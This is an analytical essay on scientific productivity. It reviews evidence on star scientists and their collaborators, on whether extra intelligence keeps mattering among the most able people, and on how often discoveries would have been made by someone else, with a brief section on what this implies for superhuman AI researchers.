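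There is good evidence that an author's name affects how others receive the work. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, used to announce some new proposals with only the first author's name followed by "et al.", which hid any famous coauthors. Agrawal and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Simcoe and Waguespack that made use of this practice. Proposals were significantly more likely to be published, and got more attention in online discussions, when the announcement showed a high-status name.

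Prominence, however, seems to have only a small effect on citations. When the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder, appoints a scientist as an investigator, the quality of the scientist's existing papers doesn't change, so any rise in their citations must come from the scientist's new prominence. According to a 2013 study that Nintil reviews, the rise averaged about one citation per paper. Papers from the year before the appointment gained about three at first, and older ones gained nothing. The Coles had found something similar in physics. Scientists who were about to win a Nobel Prize averaged 62 citations in 1961, compared with 42 for recent winners and 5.5 for the average scientist.

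Funding may matter more. Eight years after winning a major early grant, young Dutch scientists had received about three times as much funding as those who missed out, and were twice as likely to have become full professors. Nintil points out that the winners already had better records, even near the cutoff, so the grant doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, Q does not adjust for funding, so it probably overstates differences in research quality.

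### When stars die

Sudden deaths come closer to an experiment, because they remove stars for reasons unrelated to their collaborators. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They followed 5,267 of the stars' coauthors at American medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose star collaborators were still alive. They then compared changes in the two groups' output, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals.

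The coauthors' output fell by 8% relative to the comparison group, or by 5% counting only papers they wrote without the star. The loss took three or four years to become clear and never went away. Since the average star had 47 coauthors, the total loss was roughly the output of two to four of them, on top of whatever the star would have written.

Azoulay and colleagues think the coauthors lost a source of ideas. The average pair had last published together nine years before the death, so interrupted projects can't explain much of the decline. Coauthors did not lose significantly more if the star had ties to the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They did lose more if they worked on the same topics as the star. The loss was about 11% when the star was in the top quarter by citations and about 3% otherwise, although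 this difference is only marginally significant. Part of the loss may be good advice. Agrawal and colleagues cite Oettl's finding that after an especially helpful scientist died, coauthors published just as many papers but of lower quality.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 stars had worked before they died with about 31,000 similar subfields whose stars had survived. Leaving out the stars' own papers, the number of papers by the dead stars' collaborators fell by 20.7% after the deaths, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

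Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and it was strongest among papers that later became very highly cited. The newcomers took on the subfield's central questions, but they drew on more recent research from outside it and mostly didn't build on the star's work. Few stars could have kept them out directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on an NIH grant panel and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, because the growth occurred mainly where the star had been especially eminent.

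So a star's presence can hide what other people are able to do. This is limited evidence in favour of headcount. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, so they gave up other work to enter the dead star's subfield. Their papers had a high impact but didn't radically disrupt earlier work. Growth was also largest where the star's research had been losing momentum, so the newcomers may have been replacing stars who were past their best.

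Neither study can show whether anyone else would have found the stars' ideas. Both measure how a star's death affects other people's output, which can fall because they lose the star's help or rise because the star leaves room for them. A subfield's output could recover completely even if it never got an idea that only the dead star would have had, and it could shrink even if somebody else had the star's idea a year later.

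The stars in the first study also died late in their careers, at 57 on average and after publishing about 139 papers, which everyone could continue to use. Under the random-impact rule, a scientist who dies after writing three quarters of the papers expected over a lifetime has a three-in-four chance of having already written the best one. Learning what a star's ideas are worth would require removing the star at the start of their career. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang say they can think of no experiment that would do this. The nearest substitute is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same finding.

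### Dismissals, arrivals and hires

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities, including some of the world's best scientists. The economist Fabian Waldinger studied the colleagues who stayed. Agrawal and colleagues report that his 2012 paper found no harm to the productivity of scientists in the same departments. They suggest that this differs from the later American results because scientists worked in teams much less in the 1930s. But the results may not conflict. In the study of 112 deaths, coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more than coauthors elsewhere, so working near a star may never have mattered much.

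Waldinger (2016) found that the departments themselves produced much less after losing their stars, because they could no longer attract other successful scientists.

Agrawal and colleagues followed 140 departments of evolutionary biology from 1980 to 2008 and compared those that recruited a star with those that didn't. Output per scientist rose by 46% after a star arrived. Scientists who were already there contributed nothing to this increase on balance, since those in related areas became more productive while those in unrelated areas became less productive, perhaps because resources went elsewhere. Most of the gain came from later recruits, whose average quality rose by more than 64%.

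A department that wants to improve should probably hire a star, especially if it isn't already highly ranked. Science as a whole gains much less, because the better recruits a star attracts would otherwise have worked somewhere else. Agrawal and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect, since a department with new money might hire a star but improve for other reasons.

The arrival of many Soviet mathematicians in the United States after 1992 provided a test of what a whole group of able researchers contributes. They brought results and methods that Western mathematicians often didn't know. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) that American mathematicians who worked in the same areas as the newcomers became less productive and were less likely to write exceptionally influential papers. Some moved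 to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' own papers made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much.

The study is better evidence about competition for jobs than about what the newcomers discovered. The number of mathematics posts and the space in leading journals didn't grow to match the number of mathematicians. With both nearly fixed, newcomers push others out however good their ideas are, and the number of papers can stay flat while the ideas in them get deeper, so the findings don't establish that excellent extra researchers add little.

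In companies, the benefit of stars seems to depend on the kind of work. *Unleash the Power of Star Inventors for Innovation*, a summary of research from the Journal of Management Studies, credits star inventors with major breakthroughs but warns that a laboratory with too many of them can get worse at incremental improvements. Stars prefer prominent projects, so a laboratory also needs people to do the less prominent work.

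### The people who follow stars

In *The innovation trade-off*, Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2025) found that scientists closely connected to stars did less innovative work, the opposite of what we might expect if stars are a source of ideas. They studied scientists who published in American Physical Society journals, and measured connection by how often a scientist cited stars, which also tracks how often they worked together. Closely connected scientists published more, received more citations and wrote about somewhat more varied topics, but their work was less disruptive and repeated more of the same ideas. Without the papers they coauthored with stars, their output was also much smaller. Scientists who published just as much without working with stars were more innovative, and had comparable citation rates after an adjustment for the stars' prestige.

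Plonka's bachelor's thesis, *Independent Thinkers and Scientific Progress* (2024), explains the measures used in an earlier version of this work and repeats part of it for computer science. The innovation score counts pairs of terms that no earlier paper had used together. Stars are the top 0.1% of authors by h-index, the largest number h such that an author has h papers with at least h citations each. Stars in physics scored about ten times as high on innovation as other authors, compared with a little over twice as high in computer science.

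In Plonka's thesis, computer scientists who cited stars in at least 80% of their papers scored about half as high on innovation as those who did so in fewer than 20%, yet received over ten times as many citations. Leaving out papers with star coauthors made little difference. Plonka concludes that direct collaboration isn't the main cause, and that people who often cite stars may simply work in popular areas. The sample was a random tenth of computer science papers, with fewer than two per author on average, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

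Scores like these also depend on what counts as new. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) compares two common measures across 41 million papers. One gives higher scores to papers that cite unusual combinations of journals. The other measures disruption, giving a paper a higher score when later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. Papers that score high on the first tend to score low on the second. A scientist could look original or derivative depending on the measure, although the physicists close to star scientists had low scores for both disruption and new combinations of terms.

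These correlations also do not show that stars make their followers less original. Scientists who prefer to extend existing ideas have good reason to work near the people who produce them, and working out the consequences of a new idea often takes many people. The followers' low scores may reflect the kind of work they chose more than their ability.

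## Does extra ability still matter among the most able people?

A scientist's record reflects luck, funding and fame as well as ability. Psychologists and economists can partly address this problem by measuring ability in childhood or adolescence, before anyone has a scientific reputation, and then looking at what those people achieved decades later.

Much of this research concerns the *threshold hypothesis*, the claim that above some level, more ability no longer adds to creative achievement. The usual cut-off is an IQ of 120, which about one person in 11 exceeds. If the hypothesis held for research, a laboratory would gain nothing by replacing scientists with an IQ of 125 by equally motivated ones with an IQ of 155.

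The idea goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who studied *divergent thinking*, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question, such as what a tin can could be used for. Guilford thought that a high IQ was almost necessary for doing this well, but not sufficient. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* that later researchers turned this into a different claim, the threshold hypothesis, which says that average creativity stops rising above a certain IQ. If Guilford was right, a plot of creativity scores against IQ fills a triangle, because people with a low IQ all have low creativity scores while people with a high IQ can have any score. The average can still rise across the whole range of IQ. For example, if creativity scores are spread evenly between zero and a maximum that rises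 with IQ, the average is half that maximum, so it rises too. Guilford and a colleague found triangles in most of their plots, but no point at which the average stopped rising.

The threshold hypothesis is appealing partly because it implies that most people could be highly creative, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. Some supporters also cite weak evidence from the psychologist Lewis Terman's long-running study of gifted children, which showed that a high IQ doesn't guarantee eminence. Eminence is so rare that hardly any children with an IQ of 150 would achieve it, even if they were ten times as likely to do so as children with an IQ of 130.

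### How a false plateau arises

Researchers have often tested the hypothesis by splitting a sample at IQ 120 and comparing the correlation between intelligence and creativity in the two halves. This method can make the benefit of extra intelligence appear to level off when it doesn't. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 in the whole population and each extra IQ point adds the same amount of creativity at every level. IQ varies much less among people above 120 than among people below it, with a standard deviation of about 6 points compared with 13. Other influences therefore account for a larger share of the differences in creativity among the high scorers, and the correlation is about 0.13 above the cut-off, compared with 0.26 below it.

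A small sample makes this worse. Among 300 people chosen at random, only about 27 have an IQ above 120, but a researcher would need nearly 500 people in that range for a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13. A researcher who finds a clear correlation below the cut-off and none above it may have tested too few people above it.

Tests that are too easy also make extra ability seem to stop mattering at the top, because able people all score near the maximum and the small differences that remain are mostly luck.

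Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019), in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, describe another way that an apparent threshold can arise. They simulated 400 people whose true intelligence and creativity were unrelated, then multiplied both of each person's scores by the same number between 0 and 1 to represent illness or lack of effort on the day of the test. The measured scores had a correlation of 0.32 below an IQ of 120 and −0.09 above it, because people who were ill or hadn't tried scored badly on both tests.

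Studies with better methods have mostly found no threshold at an IQ of 120. Weiss and colleagues analysed two samples of about 450 people each without splitting them into groups, found no threshold in either, and recommend abandoning the idea. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* describes an earlier meta-analysis by Kim in which the average correlation was 0.24 below an IQ of 120 and 0.20 above it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

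*Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger test, with 9,358 students in Hong Kong aged 6 to 20. Their average IQ was almost exactly 120, the usual cut-off, so thousands of them were above it. Chiang and colleagues found no significant change in the relationship between IQ and creative potential at 120, but they did find one at about 102. Below 102, students with ten more IQ points thought of about one more use for an everyday object on average, compared with only about 0.3 more above that level.

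Extra intelligence still helped above 102, but less. The evidence for any break is also mixed. One statistical test supported it, but on a measure that penalises complicated models, the model with a break was only about two points better than a straight line, and Chiang and colleagues treat differences of six to ten points as strong evidence. They also measured creativity only by counting the uses that students listed, and someone who thinks of 15 uses for a newspaper instead of 12 isn't obviously more likely to find a new algorithm.

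### The top 1 per cent

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, led by the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, has followed several groups of American children who took the SAT, a university entrance test meant for 17- and 18-year-olds, by the age of 13. Testing them this early separates children who would nearly all score close to the maximum a few years later. In *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), Lubinski and Benbow point out that IQs in the top 1% run from about 135 to above 200, which is more than a third of the whole range of ability. If extra ability stopped mattering at an IQ of 120, differences within this group should predict nothing.

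Researchers divided over 2,300 people, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their combined maths and verbal scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were much more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a patent, a doctorate, or a scientific or literary publication. They were also more likely to be among the top 5% of earners. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population, in which about 1% of people hold a patent and fewer than 1% have published a scientific paper.

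Children with higher scores might do better only because they get into better universities and stay there longer. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tested this by comparing people with the same level of degree. Among 1,586 participants in the top 1%, the share with a patent or scientific publication rose with their maths score at 13, whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Lubinski and Benbow report similar findings after accounting for the quality of people's universities. Neither comparison rules out differences in ambition or family support.

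The evidence on academic posts is more limited. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) reports that 18 participants later held tenure-track posts in maths or science at one of the top 50 American universities. Their average maths score at 13 was 697, close to the 700 that put a child in the top 1 in 10,000 at that age. A score of 500 put a child in the top 1 in 200.

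But tenure rates rise less clearly with ability than this suggests. Lubinski and Benbow describe two groups of people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in maths or verbal reasoning, one from their own study and one from a similar programme at Duke University. About 30 years later, 7.5% of their own group and 4.3% of the Duke group had tenure at a research-intensive university. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports that 4.1% of people in the top 1% for maths had tenure at a major research university. The Duke group thus did hardly any better than people selected far less strictly, although its members had about ten years less to earn tenure.

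Most people with exceptional ability also don't use it for research. In the two 1-in-10,000 groups, 24% and 39% had published a peer-reviewed paper, and others had become lawyers, executives or, in one case, a professional poker player. People's choice of field depended partly on the balance of their abilities. In a group of 563, those who later held patents had been relatively strong in spatial reasoning as teenagers, while those who published in the humanities had been stronger in verbal reasoning. Because a single IQ score doesn't capture this balance, two people with the same score may differ a lot in how well they would do at a particular kind of research.

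### Olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which each country enters up to six school students to solve six difficult problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. The competitors' average score was 16 points out of 42. Even the weakest had usually won a place through national competitions, so their study is another test of whether differences in ability matter among very able people.

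Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.3% more citations, or about 29% more papers and 52% more citations for ten points. These percentages are approximate because Agarwal and Gaule took the logarithm of each count plus one to include people who had published nothing. Points on the harder problems also predicted later success better than points on the easier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if extra ability had stopped mattering.

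Part of the gain comes from who enters the profession. Only about 22% of contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and each extra point scored raised the chance of earning one by about one percentage point. A high scorer may therefore publish more than a low scorer just by becoming a mathematician.

Agarwal and Gaule therefore also compared only people with doctorates in mathematics. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as graduates of ten leading mathematics departments. The exact ratio is uncertain because only about nine contestants, or 0.2%, won one. But gold medallists also published more, received more citations and were more likely to be invited to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Their lead was much larger for the invitations and Fields Medals than for papers and citations. In Sinatra and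 colleagues' model of scientific careers, differences between people also matter most for the rarest successes.

Unlike researchers, contestants know that every problem has a solution, have only a few hours, and don't have to decide which questions are worth asking. Contest scores also depend on training. Agarwal and Gaule accept this and use "talent" to mean how well a teenager solves problems, whether that comes from natural ability or practice.

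Agarwal and Gaule's results also show how much depends on opportunity. Contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule took these percentages directly from the coefficients of a regression on logarithms, and converting them exactly gives 29% and 43%. Either way, the gap is about as large as that associated with scoring 12 points lower. Contestants from low-income countries were also about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics. Among those from rich countries, 26% earned one.

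Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and their most able students may need to earn more money sooner than a career in mathematics allows. Agarwal and Gaule also consider whether contestants from these countries trained harder to get the same score, or cared less about mathematics for its own sake. They can't say which explanation is right. Whatever the cause, differences in ability clearly matter among Olympiad contestants, but a very able person can still produce little research.

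### Where a plateau does appear

Emanuel Jauk and colleagues (2013) provide some of the best-known evidence for a threshold. They gave about 300 people an intelligence test and asked them to think of unusual uses for a can, a knife and a hairdryer, among other tasks. They estimated from the data where the relationship between intelligence and creativity changed, instead of assuming a cut-off of 120. The relationship changed at an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas. For originality, the threshold was about 100 when the standard was a couple of original ideas and about 120 when it was many.

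So the threshold was higher when the task was harder. This suggests that the amount of intelligence people need depends on the task, not that there is a single level above which intelligence stops helping with everything.

Jauk and colleagues found no threshold for creative achievement, which they measured by asking people what they had accomplished in eight areas, including literature, science and cooking. This is a crude measure of scientific achievement. But creative achievement is closer to finding valuable ideas than listing uses for a hairdryer is, so even this study gives little support to a threshold for research.

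Sorjonen and colleagues doubt the thresholds for creative potential too. Jauk's participants included a few with measured IQs around 60, which is surprising for people recruited through a newspaper and a university mailing list. Some may not have tried very hard, which could produce a false threshold, as in the simulation.

The other main evidence comes from pay. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied about 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a cognitive test for military service. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower on average than those just below them in pay. The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker.

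According to Fortune (2023), the researchers concluded that extreme success at work depends more on family resources or luck than on ability. They may be right about pay, but that wouldn't show that extra ability stops helping, because they looked at how able people are at each level of pay, while the threshold hypothesis is about how much people achieve at each level of ability.

Comparing the ability of people at different pay levels can give a very different answer from comparing the pay of people at different ability levels. For example, each extra IQ point might raise everyone's pay by 1% in a country where one person in a hundred inherits a family business that multiplies their pay by ten. If ability doesn't affect who inherits, the top 1% of earners will consist almost entirely of heirs of average ability. Ability would then plateau among top earners, even though extra ability raises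 pay at every level.

The study also provides little evidence about the most able people. If the average top earner has an IQ of about 115, most top earners are well below the level of the children in the American study. In that study, the ablest quarter of the top 1% did earn more than the least able quarter.

Pay is also a poor measure of what people contribute to knowledge, because a theorem, for example, is free for everyone to use. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* points out that a cognitive test taken in young adulthood doesn't measure the training, knowledge and conscientiousness that complex jobs also require. High earners could differ greatly in skill even if their average scores are the same.

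That last point also affects Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that the average ability of researchers has halved, since they inferred ability mainly from earnings. Their estimate is less reliable if high pay mostly reflects luck or family background, but it could still be about right if high pay reflects skills that the Swedish test missed.

### Beyond the human range

The evidence from gifted children and Olympiad contestants makes it unlikely that extra ability stops helping at an IQ of 120, or anywhere else that researchers have looked. It is hard to predict from this trend how much more a superhuman AI researcher would discover, because the available scales don't show how far above people such a system would be.

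An IQ score is essentially a rank. Test makers put people's results in order and assign scores so that they follow a bell curve. An IQ of 130 means roughly the top 1 in 44 people, 145 the top 1 in 740 and 160 the top 1 in 32,000. The step from 130 to 145 may not be the same increase in ability as the step from 145 to 160, just as the gap between first and second place in a race may differ from the gap between second and third. An IQ of 200 would mean the top 1 in about 76 billion, far more people than are alive, so an "IQ of 300" has no clear meaning for an AI.

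Suppose three people with IQs of 130, 145 and 160 make two, four and eight discoveries. The gain from extra ability is then accelerating. But if we relabelled the highest score as 175, which keeps everyone in the same order, discoveries would rise in a straight line with IQ. If we relabelled it as 220, extra ability would seem to bring diminishing returns. The third person still made more discoveries than the second, whichever label we use. So the evidence against a threshold above which extra ability stops mattering doesn't depend on the scale, but any prediction of how much a superhuman AI would gain depends on it.

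A point on a hard Olympiad problem predicts more than a point on an easy one, so although points aren't ranks, they don't measure equal steps of ability. The maximum score is 42, so a superhuman AI that solved every problem would get the same score as a teenager who did.

There are still good reasons to expect ability above the human range to help. It would be a strange coincidence if extra ability stopped being useful at exactly the level of the best human researchers. That level depends on biology and on how many people have been born, and neither has much to do with how hard the open problems in mathematics or computer science are. In chess, for example, programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s and kept improving, and today's programs easily beat the ones that first beat the world champion.

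The human studies may not apply well to AI systems, because they measure more than raw problem-solving. In people, abilities tend to go together, so a teenager who does well in a maths test is probably also good at learning from others and explaining results. An AI system may have a very different mix of abilities. If it were far better than any human at solving set problems but mediocre at choosing them, extrapolating from the Olympiad results would overestimate how much it could discover.

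Extra ability also can't help much with a problem that a researcher is already nearly certain to solve. In the earlier bell-curve example, the problem required an idea six standard deviations above the ordinary average, and raising an ordinary researcher's curve by one standard deviation made success about 290 times as likely. For a researcher whose curve is already eight standard deviations higher, the same increase raises the chance of success only from 97.7% to 99.9%.

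The best chess programs now draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments make them start from unbalanced ones. Chess has fixed rules, but researchers can move on to harder problems. How much a superhuman AI researcher would gain from becoming still more able therefore depends partly on how many valuable problems it can't already solve.

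## Would someone else have made the great discoveries?

The most able researchers make more discoveries on average, but somebody else might have made the same discoveries a little later. The main evidence for this is multiple discovery. Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection. If Newton had died in childhood, mathematicians would still have had calculus from Leibniz. If most discoveries are like these, science rarely depends on any one researcher.

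In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries with more than one independent finder. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Robert Merton extended the argument in 1961. He hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*), even those that seem to have only one finder. Scientists usually drop a problem when they learn that somebody else has solved it, so some discoveries may have only one recorded finder because a second scientist stopped working on them.

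According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same invention. The economist Matt Clancy raises a more basic problem in *How common is independent discovery?*, which is that a list of examples shows that several people can have the same idea, but not how often they do.

### A chance model

Derek de Solla Price, the historian behind Price's law, compared discovery to 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples attract several hands and others none. If μ is the average number of finders per idea, the chance that an idea has exactly k finders follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution:

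P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

With μ = 1, about 37% of ideas have no finder, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested this model in 1978. He reports in *Abstracts 1-199* that it explains nearly all the variation in the number of finders per discovery in the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. So a long list of multiple discoveries doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable, because the same process leaves many ideas unfound. Simonton thought luck mattered too much for the "great genius" theory to be right either.

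The fit is less good for discoveries with many finders. This table compares Merton's list of 264 multiple discoveries with two models, each scaled to produce the same total:

| Independent finders | Merton's list | Poisson model, μ = 1 | Model in which μ varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 55 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 185 |
| 1 | not counted | 368 | 616 |
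| 0 | no record | 368 | 2,053 |

In the last column, μ differs from idea to idea, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.43. Most ideas then have a poor chance of being found, while a few have many potential finders. This model fits Merton's list better, but it implies more than five times as many undiscovered ideas. The two models differ most in the rows historians can't observe, so the list is a poor guide to how many ideas go undiscovered.

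In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined Merton's list, two other collections and 12,564 influential papers. They also found more discoveries with many finders than a Poisson model predicts. They still think Merton was right that breakthroughs are inevitable. But in their own data, they count papers as the same discovery if each displaced the same earlier paper, and two papers can make an older one obsolete without containing the same idea. Their cases also include only ideas that somebody found.

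### How often do scientists find the same thing?

Structural biology offers unusually good data on this question. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database before publication. The database keeps the structure confidential until its release, usually two to six months later. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the deposit and release dates to find teams that independently finished the same or a very similar protein before either could see the other's result.

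Between 1999 and 2017, 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5%, were in races between teams working on the same protein. Losing teams received 21% fewer citations than the winners. The count leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything, so it understates how many teams were competing.

Michaël Bikard searched for "idea twins" across biomedical research by looking for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side. He found 10,927 pairs, which account for fewer than one in a thousand of the 29.3 million papers in the database. But Clancy explains that the method can detect only pairs with enough citations and enough later papers available in full. Bikard wanted to study why one twin succeeds and the other fails, and his data suit that purpose better than estimating how common twins are.

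Rates of simultaneous discovery also differ between fields. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, looked for physics papers from the same year that later research used in nearly the same way. Of the 80 most cited papers they checked, 34 acknowledged an independent discovery of the same result. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) applied a similar method to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and could confirm only one pair on the same topic. One possible reason is that AI researchers post drafts online so quickly that rivals build on a new result instead of finishing their own version. A field could therefore have few simultaneous discoveries because its researchers communicate quickly, even if they are easy to replace.

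Clancy uses such rates to estimate how long the world would wait for an idea if its discoverer abandoned it. If somebody else has a constant chance h of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is (1 − h)²⁰. Several studies suggest that a project has a 2 to 3% chance of being beaten to publication. If a project takes a year, h is 2 to 3%, and the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Clancy considers an h of 10% plausible for an important idea, which lowers that chance to 12%.

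More people compete for ideas that look important in advance. The most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy therefore expects the main findings of science, unlike the details, to have plenty of potential discoverers. He thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. A deep new algorithm could easily be one of these.

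### The ideas missing from the lists

Nobody can list the ideas that everyone missed, and even a list of every successful discovery would overrepresent easy ones. Suppose a field has 1,000 easy ideas that average two finders each and 1,000 hard ideas that average 0.05. Under the chance model, about 594 of the easy ideas have two or more finders, but only about one of the hard ideas does. Another 48 hard ideas have a single finder, and 951 have none. Anyone who judged this field by its multiple discoveries would conclude that its researchers were easy to replace, which is true only for the easy ideas.

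Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. He adds that nobody knows how many scientists, and "of what degrees of competence", must work on a problem for it to have a good chance of being solved in a given time.

Communities that can't easily communicate can show some of what each would miss alone. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation. Clancy recounts that the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the United States who might know how to solve it. He finally got help from a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. The American community was large and very able but lacked the ideas he needed.

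### How long would the wait have been?

Secret discoveries offer another way to measure the delay, because other researchers work without knowing about them. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption method now called RSA. GCHQ kept it secret, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently four years later, in 1977. Henry Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current in 1781 but didn't publish it, and Georg Ohm published the same relation 46 years later.

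For published discoveries, we have to estimate the delay from how close other people were. They were very close to special relativity, Albert Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time for observers in steady motion. Hendrik Lorentz had published almost all the necessary equations in 1904. Henri Poincaré corrected them in a note he presented in June 1905, the month Einstein submitted his paper. The historian Olivier Darrigol has documented how much Poincaré's work overlaps with Einstein's. Both Lorentz and Poincaré kept the ether, a supposed medium for light that Einstein dismissed as unnecessary, so somebody still had to discard it. But Einstein wrote in 1955 that the theory had been ripe for discovery. A delay of a few years seems likely.

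It is much less clear that someone else would have discovered general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Other physicists were working on gravity, but the best rival theory, Gunnar Nordström's, wrongly predicted that gravity would not bend starlight. The mathematician David Hilbert came closest, presenting his own version on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein presented the final equations.

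Hilbert's work is weak evidence that general relativity would have appeared without Einstein, because Hilbert took up the problem after Einstein lectured on his unfinished theory in Göttingen in the summer of 1915. In 1997 the historians Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel also reported that the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, dated December 1915, didn't contain the final equations. Others dispute what this shows, because part of a page is missing from the proofs.

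Without Einstein, physicists might have reached general relativity by another route. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli studied equations for a type of particle that could carry gravity, and these equations match Einstein's theory when gravity is weak. In the early 1960s Richard Feynman taught a course that built general relativity from this starting point, as physicists who had never heard of Einstein's theory might have done. These dates suggest a delay of roughly 25 to 50 years. The estimate is very uncertain because Feynman knew what answer he was aiming for. It could also be too long, because astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, which gave physicists a reason to keep looking for a better one.

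Researchers discovered *backpropagation*, the standard method for training neural networks, more than once. It calculates how a small change to each of a network's adjustable numbers would affect the network's error, using the chain rule of calculus and working backwards from the output, layer by layer. Engineers including Henry Kelley used the same kind of calculation around 1960 to optimise flight paths. Seppo Linnainmaa described a general version for computer programs in his 1970 master's thesis, and Paul Werbos developed the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985, a year before the paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that made it famous. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has traced much of this history.

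The world would have had backpropagation without the 1986 paper, although the algorithm might have taken a few more years to catch on. The paper's main contribution was to show that networks trained this way could learn useful internal representations. The calculation had already existed for about 25 years, and the delay was mostly because people hadn't seen what it could do for neural networks.

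### Who were the other finders?

In most of these cases, the people who could have replaced a great scientist were exceptional themselves. Leibniz could have replaced Newton, and Poincaré, one of the best mathematicians of his time, could have replaced Einstein on special relativity. *Re-inventing Willis* lists mathematical models that scientists have repeatedly rediscovered. The statistician Ronald Fisher, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and the physicist William Shockley were among those who rediscovered the branching process, a model of how families or chain reactions grow. Historians are more likely to notice a rediscovery by someone famous, so such lists probably exaggerate how often the rediscoverers were exceptional.

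According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn accepted that inventions often take superior ability, but he treated the supply of ability as nearly constant. The stock of earlier inventions that able people could combine changed over time. His theory explains why calculus appeared in the seventeenth century rather than the seventh, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a society had many researchers and no exceptional ones.

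Merton tried to account for genius by arguing that others would eventually make all of a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would take "a considerable array of other scientists of varying degrees of talent" to do so. His main example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who shared at least 32 discoveries with some 30 other people. Several of them, such as Hermann von Helmholtz, were as eminent as he was, while others were much less so. This is some evidence that less able scientists can find part of what a genius finds. It doesn't show that they would have made Kelvin's hardest discoveries, because the ones he shared may have been easier.

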